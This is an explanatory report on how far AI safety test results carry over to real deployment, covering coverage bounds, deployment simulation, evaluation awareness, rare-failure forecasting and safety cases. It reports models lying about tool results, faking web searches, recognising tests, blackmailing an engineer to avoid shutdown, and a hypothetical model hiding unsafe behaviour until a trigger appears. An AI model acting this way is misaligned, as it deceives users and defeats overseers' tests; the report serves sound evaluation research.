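Each covered kind of input adds its share of use times its failure rate to the deployment failure rate. Its share of use is at most W times its share of the test, so the covered kinds together add at most W times the test failure rate. The uncovered kinds might fail every time, so they add at most u, their share of use. If 300 clean tests give an upper bound of 1% on the test failure rate, W is 5, and 2% of use is uncovered, the bound on the deployment failure rate is 5 × 1% + 2% = 7%.

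| W | u | Bound after 300 clean tests | Bound after 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2% | 7% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 15% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 2% | 22% | 4% |

The same formula gives the 40.6 per cent bound for the developer who tested only English chat. English chat made up all of the test and 60 per cent of use, so W was 0.6 and u was 40 per cent. In Kaur's example, W is very large because users visit the region containing the failures far more often than testers do.

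More tests shrink only the first term. If W is 5 and u is 0.2 per cent, the developer can bring the bound down to 1 per cent with 1,871 clean tests. If u is 1 per cent or more, no number of tests is enough. Measuring u doesn't require running the model. If the developer draws 300 requests at random from real traffic and all of them are of kinds the test covers, the rule of three puts u below about 1 per cent. This requires real traffic, which a developer has before release only if an earlier product served similar users.

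The result also depends on how broadly the kinds are defined. The formula assumes that the model fails equally often on testers' and users' requests of the same kind. With broad kinds such as "fraud in English", W and u are easy to estimate, but the assumption is doubtful because testers and users word their requests differently. Narrower kinds make the assumption more plausible but W and u harder to estimate. If every exact wording were its own kind, the assumption would hold by definition, but u would be close to 100 per cent because users hardly ever repeat a test prompt word for word.

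### A bound from learning theory

Researchers in machine learning have studied a similar problem under the name of domain adaptation, in which someone trains a classifier on one kind of data and uses it on another. The best-known result comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any classifier from a given class,

error in use ≤ error in the test + D + λ.

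The rate at which two classifiers in the class disagree can differ between test inputs and deployment inputs. D is the largest such difference for any pair. λ is the lowest sum of test error and deployment error that a single classifier in the class can achieve. For a chat model, the classifier could be the model's decision whether to refuse a request, and an error would be a wrong decision.

D and λ are both hard to measure for a language model. Estimating D requires a sample of users' prompts, though nobody has to grade them. The bigger difficulty is that language models can draw almost any distinction between texts. If some pair of classifiers disagrees on nearly all test prompts and almost never on users' prompts, D is close to 1 and the bound allows any error rate. To measure λ, the developer would need to know the right decision for each prompt in a sample of real requests, but they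 could then estimate the model's error rate directly by running it on that sample.

The bound is still useful for identifying what can go wrong. A low test error carries over to deployment if the test inputs are hard to distinguish from deployment inputs and a single rule can work well on both. Drawing the test inputs from deployment traffic addresses the first condition.

### Simulating a deployment

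*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues that OpenAI published in June 2026, describes a method called *deployment simulation*. The researchers start with ChatGPT conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They pick a user's message at random, keep the conversation up to that point and have the unreleased model write the next reply. They use an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and a grading model to count the known kinds. After the release, they run the same grading model on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast from the simulation.

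The study used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hate, help with violent crime, invented facts and lying about tool results. It left out business accounts, use of the API (the programmers' interface), temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data. For ChatGPT as a whole, all of this excluded traffic belongs to u.

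The most common failure in GPT-5.4's real traffic was presenting information as true when the model's reasoning indicated otherwise. This occurred in about 322 of every 100,000 replies, so a random sample of 300 replies would contain no examples of it 38 per cent of the time.

Williams and colleagues first asked whether the simulation could predict which failures would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the categories both methods covered, there were 13 cases in which the failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54 per cent).

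Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts involved extremist content. None of the four models failed on any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. This clean result missed large changes in real traffic, where the failure rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. With extremism excluded, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 times, a much smaller difference than when it was included.

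The simulation was less successful at predicting the rates themselves. The researchers compared its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a simple rule, that each failure would be as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better than the rule's. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
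|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation forecast the increase in lying about tools very accurately, and the simple rule would have missed it. The simulation came closer than the rule for 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much, so the result for all 20 categories is a better guide to how far to trust a forecast.

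In 6 of 9 categories, the simulation also came closer to the real rates than estimates from the difficult prompts did. The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the real rates. They also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, so the main forecasts were not made entirely before release. They did finalize those forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the results.

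The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. This was 21 times as common in deployment as the simulation had predicted. A developer with a limit of 10 per 100,000 replies would have released the model believing it was well within that limit.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the simulated replies with its real ones. The conversations were of the same kind, so any difference had to come from the environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. To isolate the effect of different conversations, they then compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users with its simulated replies to GPT-5.2's users. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real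 environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

Reweighting can't correct this kind of error, because W and u describe only how prompts differ. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that produced the simulated replies and the software that served users. They say they have since fixed this difference, but they haven't yet shown that the fix makes forecasts for a new release more accurate.

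Traffic also changes over time. For a typical category, the failure rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI updated the models' instructions during those periods, so changes in what users asked may explain only part of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, but even those can't show how people will use an ability the old model didn't have.

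### What a clean audit rules out

Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's real traffic and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They concluded that any new kind occurred in at most about 0.003 per cent of replies. The rule of three would give a bound about seven times lower, 0.0004 per cent, but only if the audit would catch even a single case. The researchers' bound is higher because they assumed only that the audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds.

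The evidence that the audit is this sensitive comes from only one past case, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, which the audit would have found in a simulation before release. That behaviour was fairly common and easy to describe. The audit might miss a model that deceived users subtly, especially if the model's written reasoning showed no sign of it.

Tools that act on the outside world are harder to simulate, because a developer can't let an untested model delete real files to see whether it would. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. They then gave a third model one real and one simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had little information. When the imitator could consult the original session,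 the code as it stood on that date, records of earlier tool calls and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Realistic responses help, but they don't guarantee accurate estimates of failure rates.

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers repeated the chat study with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. For each of three models, they generated replies in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models would have the higher failure rate 64 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to settle a close comparison. Prompts that were two or three years old still gave a rough idea of which failures were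 common, at least for OpenAI's models.

### The same prompt through a different interface

Differences in environment also affect ordinary tests, which usually send prompts through the API, while most people use the chat page. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared the two in a study published in August. They took 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. They put each one to GPT-5.3 Instant three times in each of four settings, which gave 4,812 responses. These are the percentages of correct answers:

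| Benchmark | API, no search | Chat page, no search | API, web search | Chat page, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9 | 79.1 | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| SafetyBench | 88.5 | 85.9 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

Web search lowered accuracy in every comparison, by up to 8 percentage points. On SafetyBench it also reversed the order, so the chat page did better than the API. A developer therefore can't predict how the chat page will behave by applying one fixed correction to API results.

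Random variation explains only part of the difference between the API and chat results. On SafetyBench without search, two API responses to the same question disagreed 4.3 per cent of the time, two chat responses 8.2 per cent, and an API response and a chat response 10.3 per cent. Across both benchmarks, the odds of disagreement were about 1.5 times as high between interfaces as within one.

These results are weak evidence of how often a model causes harm. Choosing the wrong answer to a question about safety isn't the same as helping with a crime, and the model refused to answer only six times in the whole study. But it refused three of the four questions involved in only one of three runs under the same conditions, so a single run doesn't reliably show whether the model will refuse a question again. A developer should treat the interface and web search as part of the input when working out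 u. If half of all use has search switched on and the test is always run with it off, the test doesn't cover that half.

### When a model recognises the test

A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability or tendency called *evaluation awareness*. This can work like the cues behind conditional misalignment, except that the cue is present in the test and missing in use.

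Williams and colleagues measured in several ways how well GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use. In one, they showed a complete conversation to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. The copy classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of conversations from ordinary tests as tests. It also classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, mostly ones in which users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. It classified 5.1 per cent of conversations from simulated deployments as tests.

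These numbers show how little the bound from Ben-David and colleagues can offer here. If the class of classifiers includes one as good as this copy, and one that never flags anything, D is at least 0.93. With an error of 1 per cent in the test, the bound on the error in use would be over 94 per cent. (The copy read the replies as well as the prompts, but it seems to have relied mainly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.)

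A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while answering, so the researchers also checked how often GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was in a test of its alignment. It did so in 26.8 per cent of runs on a set of tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Most of the mentions in the scheming tests came from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 43.7 per cent, and the rate on several others was zero. On SWE-Bench, a coding test, the copy classified every conversation as a test, but the model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test.

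Recognition does the most damage when the model behaves well because it has noticed the test. In the worst case, it never fails on a test prompt it recognises. Only the unrecognised prompts then provide evidence, and the developer has to divide the bound by their share of the test. The same correction applies to a grader that misses some failures. For 300 clean tests:

| Share of test prompts recognised | Bound on the failure rate when the model doesn't recognise a test |
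|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 99% |

The 26.8 per cent in this table is closer to how often GPT-5.2 noticed a test while answering than the 98.9 per cent, which doesn't measure that. Using the 26.8 per cent would give a bound of about 1.4 per cent for the scheming tests. But a model may notice a test without mentioning it, so the true share of tests it noticed could be much higher.

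Recognising a test does not bias the estimate if the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The estimate is also unbiased if the model thinks it is being tested equally often in testing and in use, because the effect on its behaviour is then the same in both. The main advantage of deployment simulation here is that the model thought it was being tested about as often as it did in real traffic. If a model behaves worse when it thinks it is being tested, the test will overstate the danger.

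In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to tell test conversations from real ones. The best, Qwen3-14B, rated a random test conversation as more likely to be a test than a random real one 71 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for people. Many models relied on format. When the researchers used prompts whose format didn't reveal which were tests, the best score fell to 62 per cent, and some previously strong models did no better than chance.

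The researchers then tested 35 models on 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2 per cent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and slightly further, to 12.2 per cent, when it said that the situation was real.

Nayan and colleagues argue that models' recognising tests makes their scores too optimistic. This experiment doesn't support that for open models, and another of theirs suggests the opposite. When they adjusted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to make it treat prompts more like tests, it gave more harmful answers, and adjusting them towards "real use" made it safer. Neither result rules out the problem in more capable models, which are better at recognising tests and may have more reason to behave differently during them.

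Calling a request hypothetical sometimes had a larger effect. It raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B, though the average across all models hardly changed. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused 10.7 per cent of hypothetical requests outright, compared with 16.5 per cent of real ones. It clearly complied with about 11 per cent of each, so ambiguous answers replaced most of the missing refusals.

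Models that were better at spotting tests tended to be less affected by framing, with a correlation of −0.79. High recognition alone is therefore a poor reason to reject a clean result. Measuring the change in behaviour directly is more useful. Nayan and colleagues recommend running matched prompts that differ only in how much they resemble a test and reporting the difference in failure rates. To check for noise, they also ran identical harmless prompts twice and found an average difference of only 0.14 percentage points.

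### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Even a perfect simulation can miss a rare failure. If a model causes a catastrophe once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it in a simulation of a million is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 = 9.5%.

If a failure occurs in one of every 10 million conversations, testers would need to sample about 30 million conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A service that handles a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures.

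In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures in deployment from smaller tests. They use each prompt's failure rate. A prompt that got a safe reply in the test could still fail one time in a thousand or one time in a billion.

Their method first estimates each prompt's failure rate, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to a harmful reply or by sampling many replies. It then takes the ten prompts with the highest rates and fits a line to them. If p is the failure rate of the worst prompt expected among n prompts, the method assumes that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose p is 0.01 per cent among 100 prompts and 0.1 per cent among 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter, and the forecast continues the pattern:

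| Number of prompts | −ln p | Failure rate of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 5.4% |

In this way, a test in which every reply was safe can still reveal a risk of unsafe replies. Extreme value theory justifies this inference. This branch of statistics shows that the highest values in large samples often follow one of a few patterns.

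Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average and underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

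Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word that would make the instructions useful. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Angell and colleagues developed a way to estimate failure rates with fewer samples. They alter a model's activations to make an unsafe version of it, collect harmful replies from that version, and weight each reply by how much more or less likely the original model is to produce it than the unsafe version is. The unsafe version provides failures to reweight even when ordinary sampling from the original model finds none. On 313 harmful requests, the estimates broadly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request while using 10 to 20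 times fewer samples.

Their ordinary samples also show that testing one reply per request can miss harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

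Small changes in wording also affected the risk. For a request about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording, but 19 per cent with one ordinary paraphrase.

Angell and colleagues tested forecasts for unseen prompts using 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. They randomly assigned 30 per cent of the 7,725 paraphrases to a test set and used it to predict the worst failure rates in the rest. The predictions were accurate, but this was an easy version of the problem. Almost every request had paraphrases in both sets, so the unseen prompts were new wordings of familiar requests. They also outnumbered the test prompts by only 2.3 to 1.

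Both methods assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and leave changes in the distribution to later work. From the ten worst prompts in an English test, a tester may learn a lot about how the model will handle a million more English prompts of the same kind, but can't detect a failure that occurs only in Yoruba or only when a cue is present. Angell and colleagues' method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

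The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the chance of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. Researchers would study how the model computes its answers and estimate how often the conditions necessary for a catastrophe occur together. If a catastrophe required 20 features to be active at once, and each was active 1 per cent of the time, the estimate would be 0.01^20, or 10^−40, for independent features, but 1 per cent for features that were always active together. In its experiments up to that point, the Center had not outperformed methods based on importance sampling, the kind of reweighting that Angell and colleagues use.

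This approach also needs a distribution of inputs to start from. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that pretends to be safe while waiting for an input it expects in real use, such as the solution to a code that nobody has yet broken. If the testers can't produce that input, they can't find out how the model would respond to it. Their estimate could be exactly right for every input in their distribution and still not cover this one.

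## Testing the assumption of similarity and wording the claim

Researchers found the gaps between languages, between chat and tool use, and between test prompts and real traffic by testing both groups in each comparison. A developer can do the same on a small scale instead of assuming that the groups are alike.

### Predicting one slice from the others

A developer who has tested several slices can check whether the results on some predict the results on others. The developer sets one slice aside, predicts its failure rate from the rest with a 95 per cent range, and compares that range with the slice's own result, then repeats this for every slice. If about 95 per cent of the results fall inside their ranges, the data fit the degree of similarity the developer assumed. If many fall outside, the slices differ more than assumed, and predictions for untested slices need wider ranges.

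Neuwinger and colleagues' results for Danish, Dutch, German, Norwegian and Swedish show how this can distinguish between two models. For Llama-3.1-8B, a developer using those five languages would have predicted an English failure rate of about 10 per cent, close to the actual 9.9. For Olmo-3-7B, the developer would have predicted more than 13 per cent, but the actual rate was 1.3. That prediction would have been too pessimistic, but the developer would have learned from the error not to predict the other languages from English.

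If the tested languages are a random sample and the tests measure each rate accurately, the chance that the next language is worse than all K tested ones is 1/(K + 1), because each of the K + 1 languages is equally likely to be the worst. The chance is 1 in 6 after five languages and 1 in 21 after twenty. The formula doesn't limit how much worse the next language could be.

The check is too easy when the set contains closely related languages. Results in Danish will probably predict results in Norwegian well, but that is little evidence that they would predict results in Korean, so the developer should set aside whole language families as well as single languages. The check is also too easy when every slice is clean. Each prediction of "no failures" then comes true, but a slice with a failure rate of 2 per cent has a 55 per cent chance of showing no failures in 30 tests. To get some failures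 to predict, the developer can use harder prompts, or an earlier, weaker model if its slices are likely to differ in the same way.

### Changing one feature at a time

The studies of tool use relied on matched prompts, which are two versions of the same request that differ in one feature, such as language or the presence of tools. Suppose that out of 300 pairs, both versions fail in two, only the original fails in one, and only the changed version fails in seven. The changed version's failure rate is then higher by (7 − 1)/300, or 2 percentage points. Only the eight pairs with different outcomes help show whether the change had an effect. If it had none, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would still occur about 7 per cent of the time, so the developer would need more pairs to be sure.

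*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses variations of this kind to check claims in a model's documentation. Its opening example is a benchmark prompt that Claude Opus 4.8 refuses. The method generates variations of the prompt and compares the replies with the reply to the original.

A changed feature can affect the grader as well as the model. Gugg (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, adapted the inputs of toxicity benchmarks to particular subject areas and found that the classifiers generally detected less harm. The size of the effect varied between benchmarks and models, and was least consistent on HarmBench. Gugg suspects that specialist vocabulary causes the classifiers to miss harm. The models may also have behaved better, so a developer who sees a drop in detected harm should have people grade a sample of responses to both the original and adapted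 inputs.

Matched prompts also miss failures that occur only when two features change at once. A model might be safe in Yoruba chat and safe with tools in English, but unsafe with tools in Yoruba. Six features with two settings each give 64 combinations, and changing one feature at a time from a single starting point covers only seven of them.

### Small probes of distant slices

To look for large differences, a developer can run short tests on many slices that seem least like the tested ones, such as a language with little text online, a very long conversation or an unfamiliar tool. Thirty random prompts per slice will usually produce at least one failure if the slice fails on 10 per cent of prompts. If one slice is unsafe and another is safe, the results for those two had separate causes.

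*SAGE-Eval* (2025) also spreads its tests widely. It turns 104 established safety facts, for example that melon balls can choke a small child, into 10,428 test scenarios in seven subject areas, about 100 per fact. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed on 58 per cent of the facts. That figure is too old to describe current models, but developers can use the design to see which facts a model fails to apply in new situations.

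Short probes usually miss failure rates of 1 per cent or less. More seriously, all three methods start from a list of slices or features, so they miss any slice that nobody thought to define. In January 2026, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. Of these, 170 (81 per cent) tested only known risks that the designers had defined in advance. Another 33 looked for new forms of risks that researchers already expected, and only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. Familiar labels can also hide slices. The review cites work in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into separate groups, such as planning an act and playing a role in a story.

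A random sample of real traffic helps because it can be drawn without a list of input groups, although it rarely includes inputs from small groups. Yu and colleagues also recommend having language models write new tests and sorting replies by what the model did instead of by topic. These methods can add groups to the list, but they can't show that the list is complete.

### Dividing a test budget

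Running probes leaves fewer tests for the slice that the developer already knows best. The two-slice model shows the effect of this shift. Suppose again that each slice has a probability of 0.8 of being safe, φ is 0.5, safe slices never fail, and unsafe slices fail on 1 per cent of inputs. The probability that both are safe starts at 0.72, and the developer can run 600 tests.

If all 600 go to slice A and come out clean, an unsafe A would have had a probability of 0.99^600, or 0.0024, of passing. The result is

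P(both safe) = 0.72 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.0024) ≈ 0.90.

If each slice gets 300 tests, an unsafe slice passes its share with probability 0.049. Before testing, the probability that exactly one slice is unsafe is 0.16, and the probability that both are is 0.12. After 600 clean tests,

P(both safe) = 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.16 × 0.049 + 0.12 × 0.049²) ≈ 0.99.

The same calculation for other values of φ gives:

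| φ | 600 clean tests on A | 300 clean tests on each slice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.976 |
| 0.5 | 0.899 | 0.989 |
| 0.9 | 0.979 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The advantage of splitting the tests shrinks from nearly 18 percentage points at φ = 0 to less than 2 at φ = 0.9. At φ = 1 it disappears, because a test on either slice is then a test of both. But the developer doesn't know φ, and tests on A alone can't measure it. With 600 tests on A, the answer could be anything from 0.80 to 0.999, depending on φ. With 300 on each slice, it is at least 0.976 for every φ in the table.

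Moving even a small share of the tests to the second slice, B, helps when failures there are common. If unsafe slices fail 10 per cent of the time, moving 30 of the 600 tests to B raises the probability that both slices are safe from 0.90 to 0.995. If they fail 1 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to 0.92.

An equal split is best here only because the developer trusts both slices equally at the start. Suppose instead that the developer is 95 per cent sure that A is safe and 80 per cent sure that B is safe, with a probability of 0.78 that both are. The probability that only B is unsafe is then 0.17, and the probability that only A is unsafe is 0.02. The best split of the 600 tests is 193 on A and 407 on B.

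### The extrapolator's circle

A developer can't test a group of inputs whose users or tools don't exist yet. Medical researchers face a similar limit when they study a poison in animals because they can't give it to people. To know that an animal is a good substitute, the researchers seem to need to know how the poison acts in people, but if they knew that, they wouldn't need the animal. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem, called the *extrapolator's circle*, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book and quotes it at length.

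Trott points out that assuming two populations are alike until there is a reason to think otherwise would make extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. Steel argues that researchers can instead compare the two populations at selected points where an important difference is likely to show, without knowing the whole process in the second population.

His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds, which cause cancer in rats but had not been found to do so in mice. Researchers compared how rats, mice and humans process the poison. The first stage was similar in all three, but in the second, mice made the poison harmless much more effectively than rats or humans did. The researchers therefore concluded, partly from studying human cells in the laboratory, that the rat was the better guide to humans. The most useful stages to compare are late ones that every effect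 has to pass through, because any earlier difference that matters will show up there.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, objects that the aflatoxin case was unusually favourable. People had already eaten aflatoxins, and those who had were more likely to get liver cancer. The researchers had to find out whether aflatoxins or hepatitis B had caused it. Predicting an effect that hasn't happened yet is harder. Free bed nets may reduce malaria in one region, but people in another might use them for fishing. Researchers can't use data on net use and infections to find out which will happen until people there have the nets. Khosrowi suggests asking local people how they would use the nets, while allowing for the chance that their answers are wrong.

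A developer has better access to a language model than a doctor has to a patient, because they can run the model on Yoruba prompts and inspect its activations at any layer. Steel's advice to compare late stages fits the evidence on languages and tools, where models often recognised harm but didn't refuse. A developer who compared only how well the model recognises harm in English and Yoruba would be checking too early a stage to catch this failure.

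Some comparisons do find shared mechanisms. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found and disabled a tiny set of a model's weights that supported harmful answers in one category, such as malware. Harmful answers in other categories, such as hate speech, also fell substantially, even though the researchers had removed prompts that belonged to both categories. This is good evidence that topics share part of the mechanism that produces harmful answers. It is weaker evidence that a model will refuse equally reliably on every topic, because refusal training may have covered one topic better than another. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights are necessary for harmful answers, not that they are the whole mechanism.

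Other comparisons find almost nothing in common. In one layer of a Llama model, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compared the five features, or directions in the model's activations, most closely tied to harm in English with the five most closely tied to harm in Hindi. The two sets shared no features, and the similarity between their directions was 0.021, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. But five features in one layer are a small part of a model, so the two languages could share a mechanism elsewhere.

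Steel's method works only if researchers know which points to compare, and nobody has found a point in language models that every refusal must pass through. Comparing mechanisms can give researchers a reason to raise or lower φ, but if the developer can run even 30 prompts in the second slice, the replies are better evidence. Developers can therefore easily escape the circle for slices such as Yoruba, but doing so is much harder for future uses and for cues that nobody has thought of.

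### Training against the test

A clean result on one group of inputs is evidence about other groups if the same cause made the model safe on all of them. Training on the test, or on close imitations of it, adds a cause of safety specific to the tested group. Suppose an assessor is 80 per cent sure that a model is safe in general. A safe model would always pass a certain test, and an unsafe one would pass 5 per cent of the time. A pass then raises the assessor's confidence to 98.8 per cent. If the developer has trained the model on similar scenarios, and an unsafe model would now pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises their confidence only to 81.6 per cent.

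In 2025 Anthropic published scenarios in which models took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer, to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why*, a 2026 Anthropic paper by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, describes training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented scenarios with a similar structure. Examples of good behaviour alone lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour on three such tests from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the model also explained its values lowered it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of them to about 1 per cent. But training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit.

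The company had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on scenarios of this kind. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from the training data. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are stronger evidence because Sonnet 4.5 and the models it was compared with also differ in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect but doesn't reduce it much overall.

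A data set one twenty-eighth the size produced the same improvement on the tests. It consisted of ordinary chats in which the model advised users who faced ethical dilemmas, whereas the tests gave the model tools and put the model itself in the dilemma. The model trained on this data also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the audit. A low failure rate is more informative after this training because the model had to apply what it had learned to a different kind of situation.

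Training doesn't always carry over like this. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compared two copies of a model, one trained on about 230,000 documents depicting well-behaved AI systems and the other on the same number depicting badly behaved ones. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions close in content to the documents. On most chat tests the two copies scored about the same, and on agent tasks neither differed significantly from a copy without the extra training. The models had no separate safety training, and the researchers call the results preliminary. Still, a developer who had used only the multiple-choice questions would have overestimated the training's effect on chat and agent tasks.

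Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can easily, and accidentally, put training pressure on behaviour they meant to keep for evaluation, and that training on scenarios like the tests may make a model better at recognising tests. A developer should therefore keep some slices out of training, record which ones, and base claims about untested slices mainly on the results from those.

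### What a safety case should state

Developers increasingly present their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) notes that the aerospace, nuclear and car industries used safety cases before leading AI developers adopted them in their safety policies. A developer whose safety case relies on tests of only some groups of inputs should state what it tested, how much of the system's use falls outside those groups, how similar it assumes the untested groups are to the tested ones, what evidence supports that assumption, and what would make it withdraw the claim.

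The tested scope has to be specific enough for a reader to tell whether a given use falls inside it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They praised the argument as unusually explicit, but Google DeepMind didn't define severe harm or specify whether "the model" included memory and tools. "Internal deployment", which the argument covered, could have meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Such gaps are common. Yu and colleagues found that only 34 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed included a statement of the risks they left out.

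Kläs and colleagues recommend estimating the share of use outside the scope by combining data on past use with deliberately pessimistic expert estimates. In their stop-sign example, this share grows over time as streets and signs change, so an estimate needs a date. A developer can also reduce the share by detecting out-of-scope use. If half of the out-of-scope cases happen abroad and a GPS check catches 99 per cent of those, the worst-case allowance for out-of-scope use falls by almost half. Kläs and colleagues advise against relying on software that flags unusual images, because nobody has a representative sample of out-of-scope images to measure its accuracy with.

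A language filter is more like the GPS check, since developers can measure it on text in known languages. Suppose the chat model's developer switches off tools and uses a filter to stop 99 per cent of the requests outside English chat, which make up 40 per cent of harmful requests. Only 0.4 per cent of all harmful requests would then reach the model untested, and the worst-case bound would fall from 40.6 per cent to

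0.6 × 1% + 0.4% = 1.0%.

The price is that people who write in other languages can't use the model.

A developer who wants to serve untested groups has to state the assumed similarity as a number, for instance that the failure rate in other languages is at most five times the upper bound for English. Yu and colleagues suggest a margin of this kind, like the safety factors engineers use. After a clean test, the developer has to multiply the upper bound by the margin, because multiplying the observed rate of zero would still give zero. Yu and colleagues also propose treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use, but a test made up of unusually difficult prompts can produce more failures than ordinary use.

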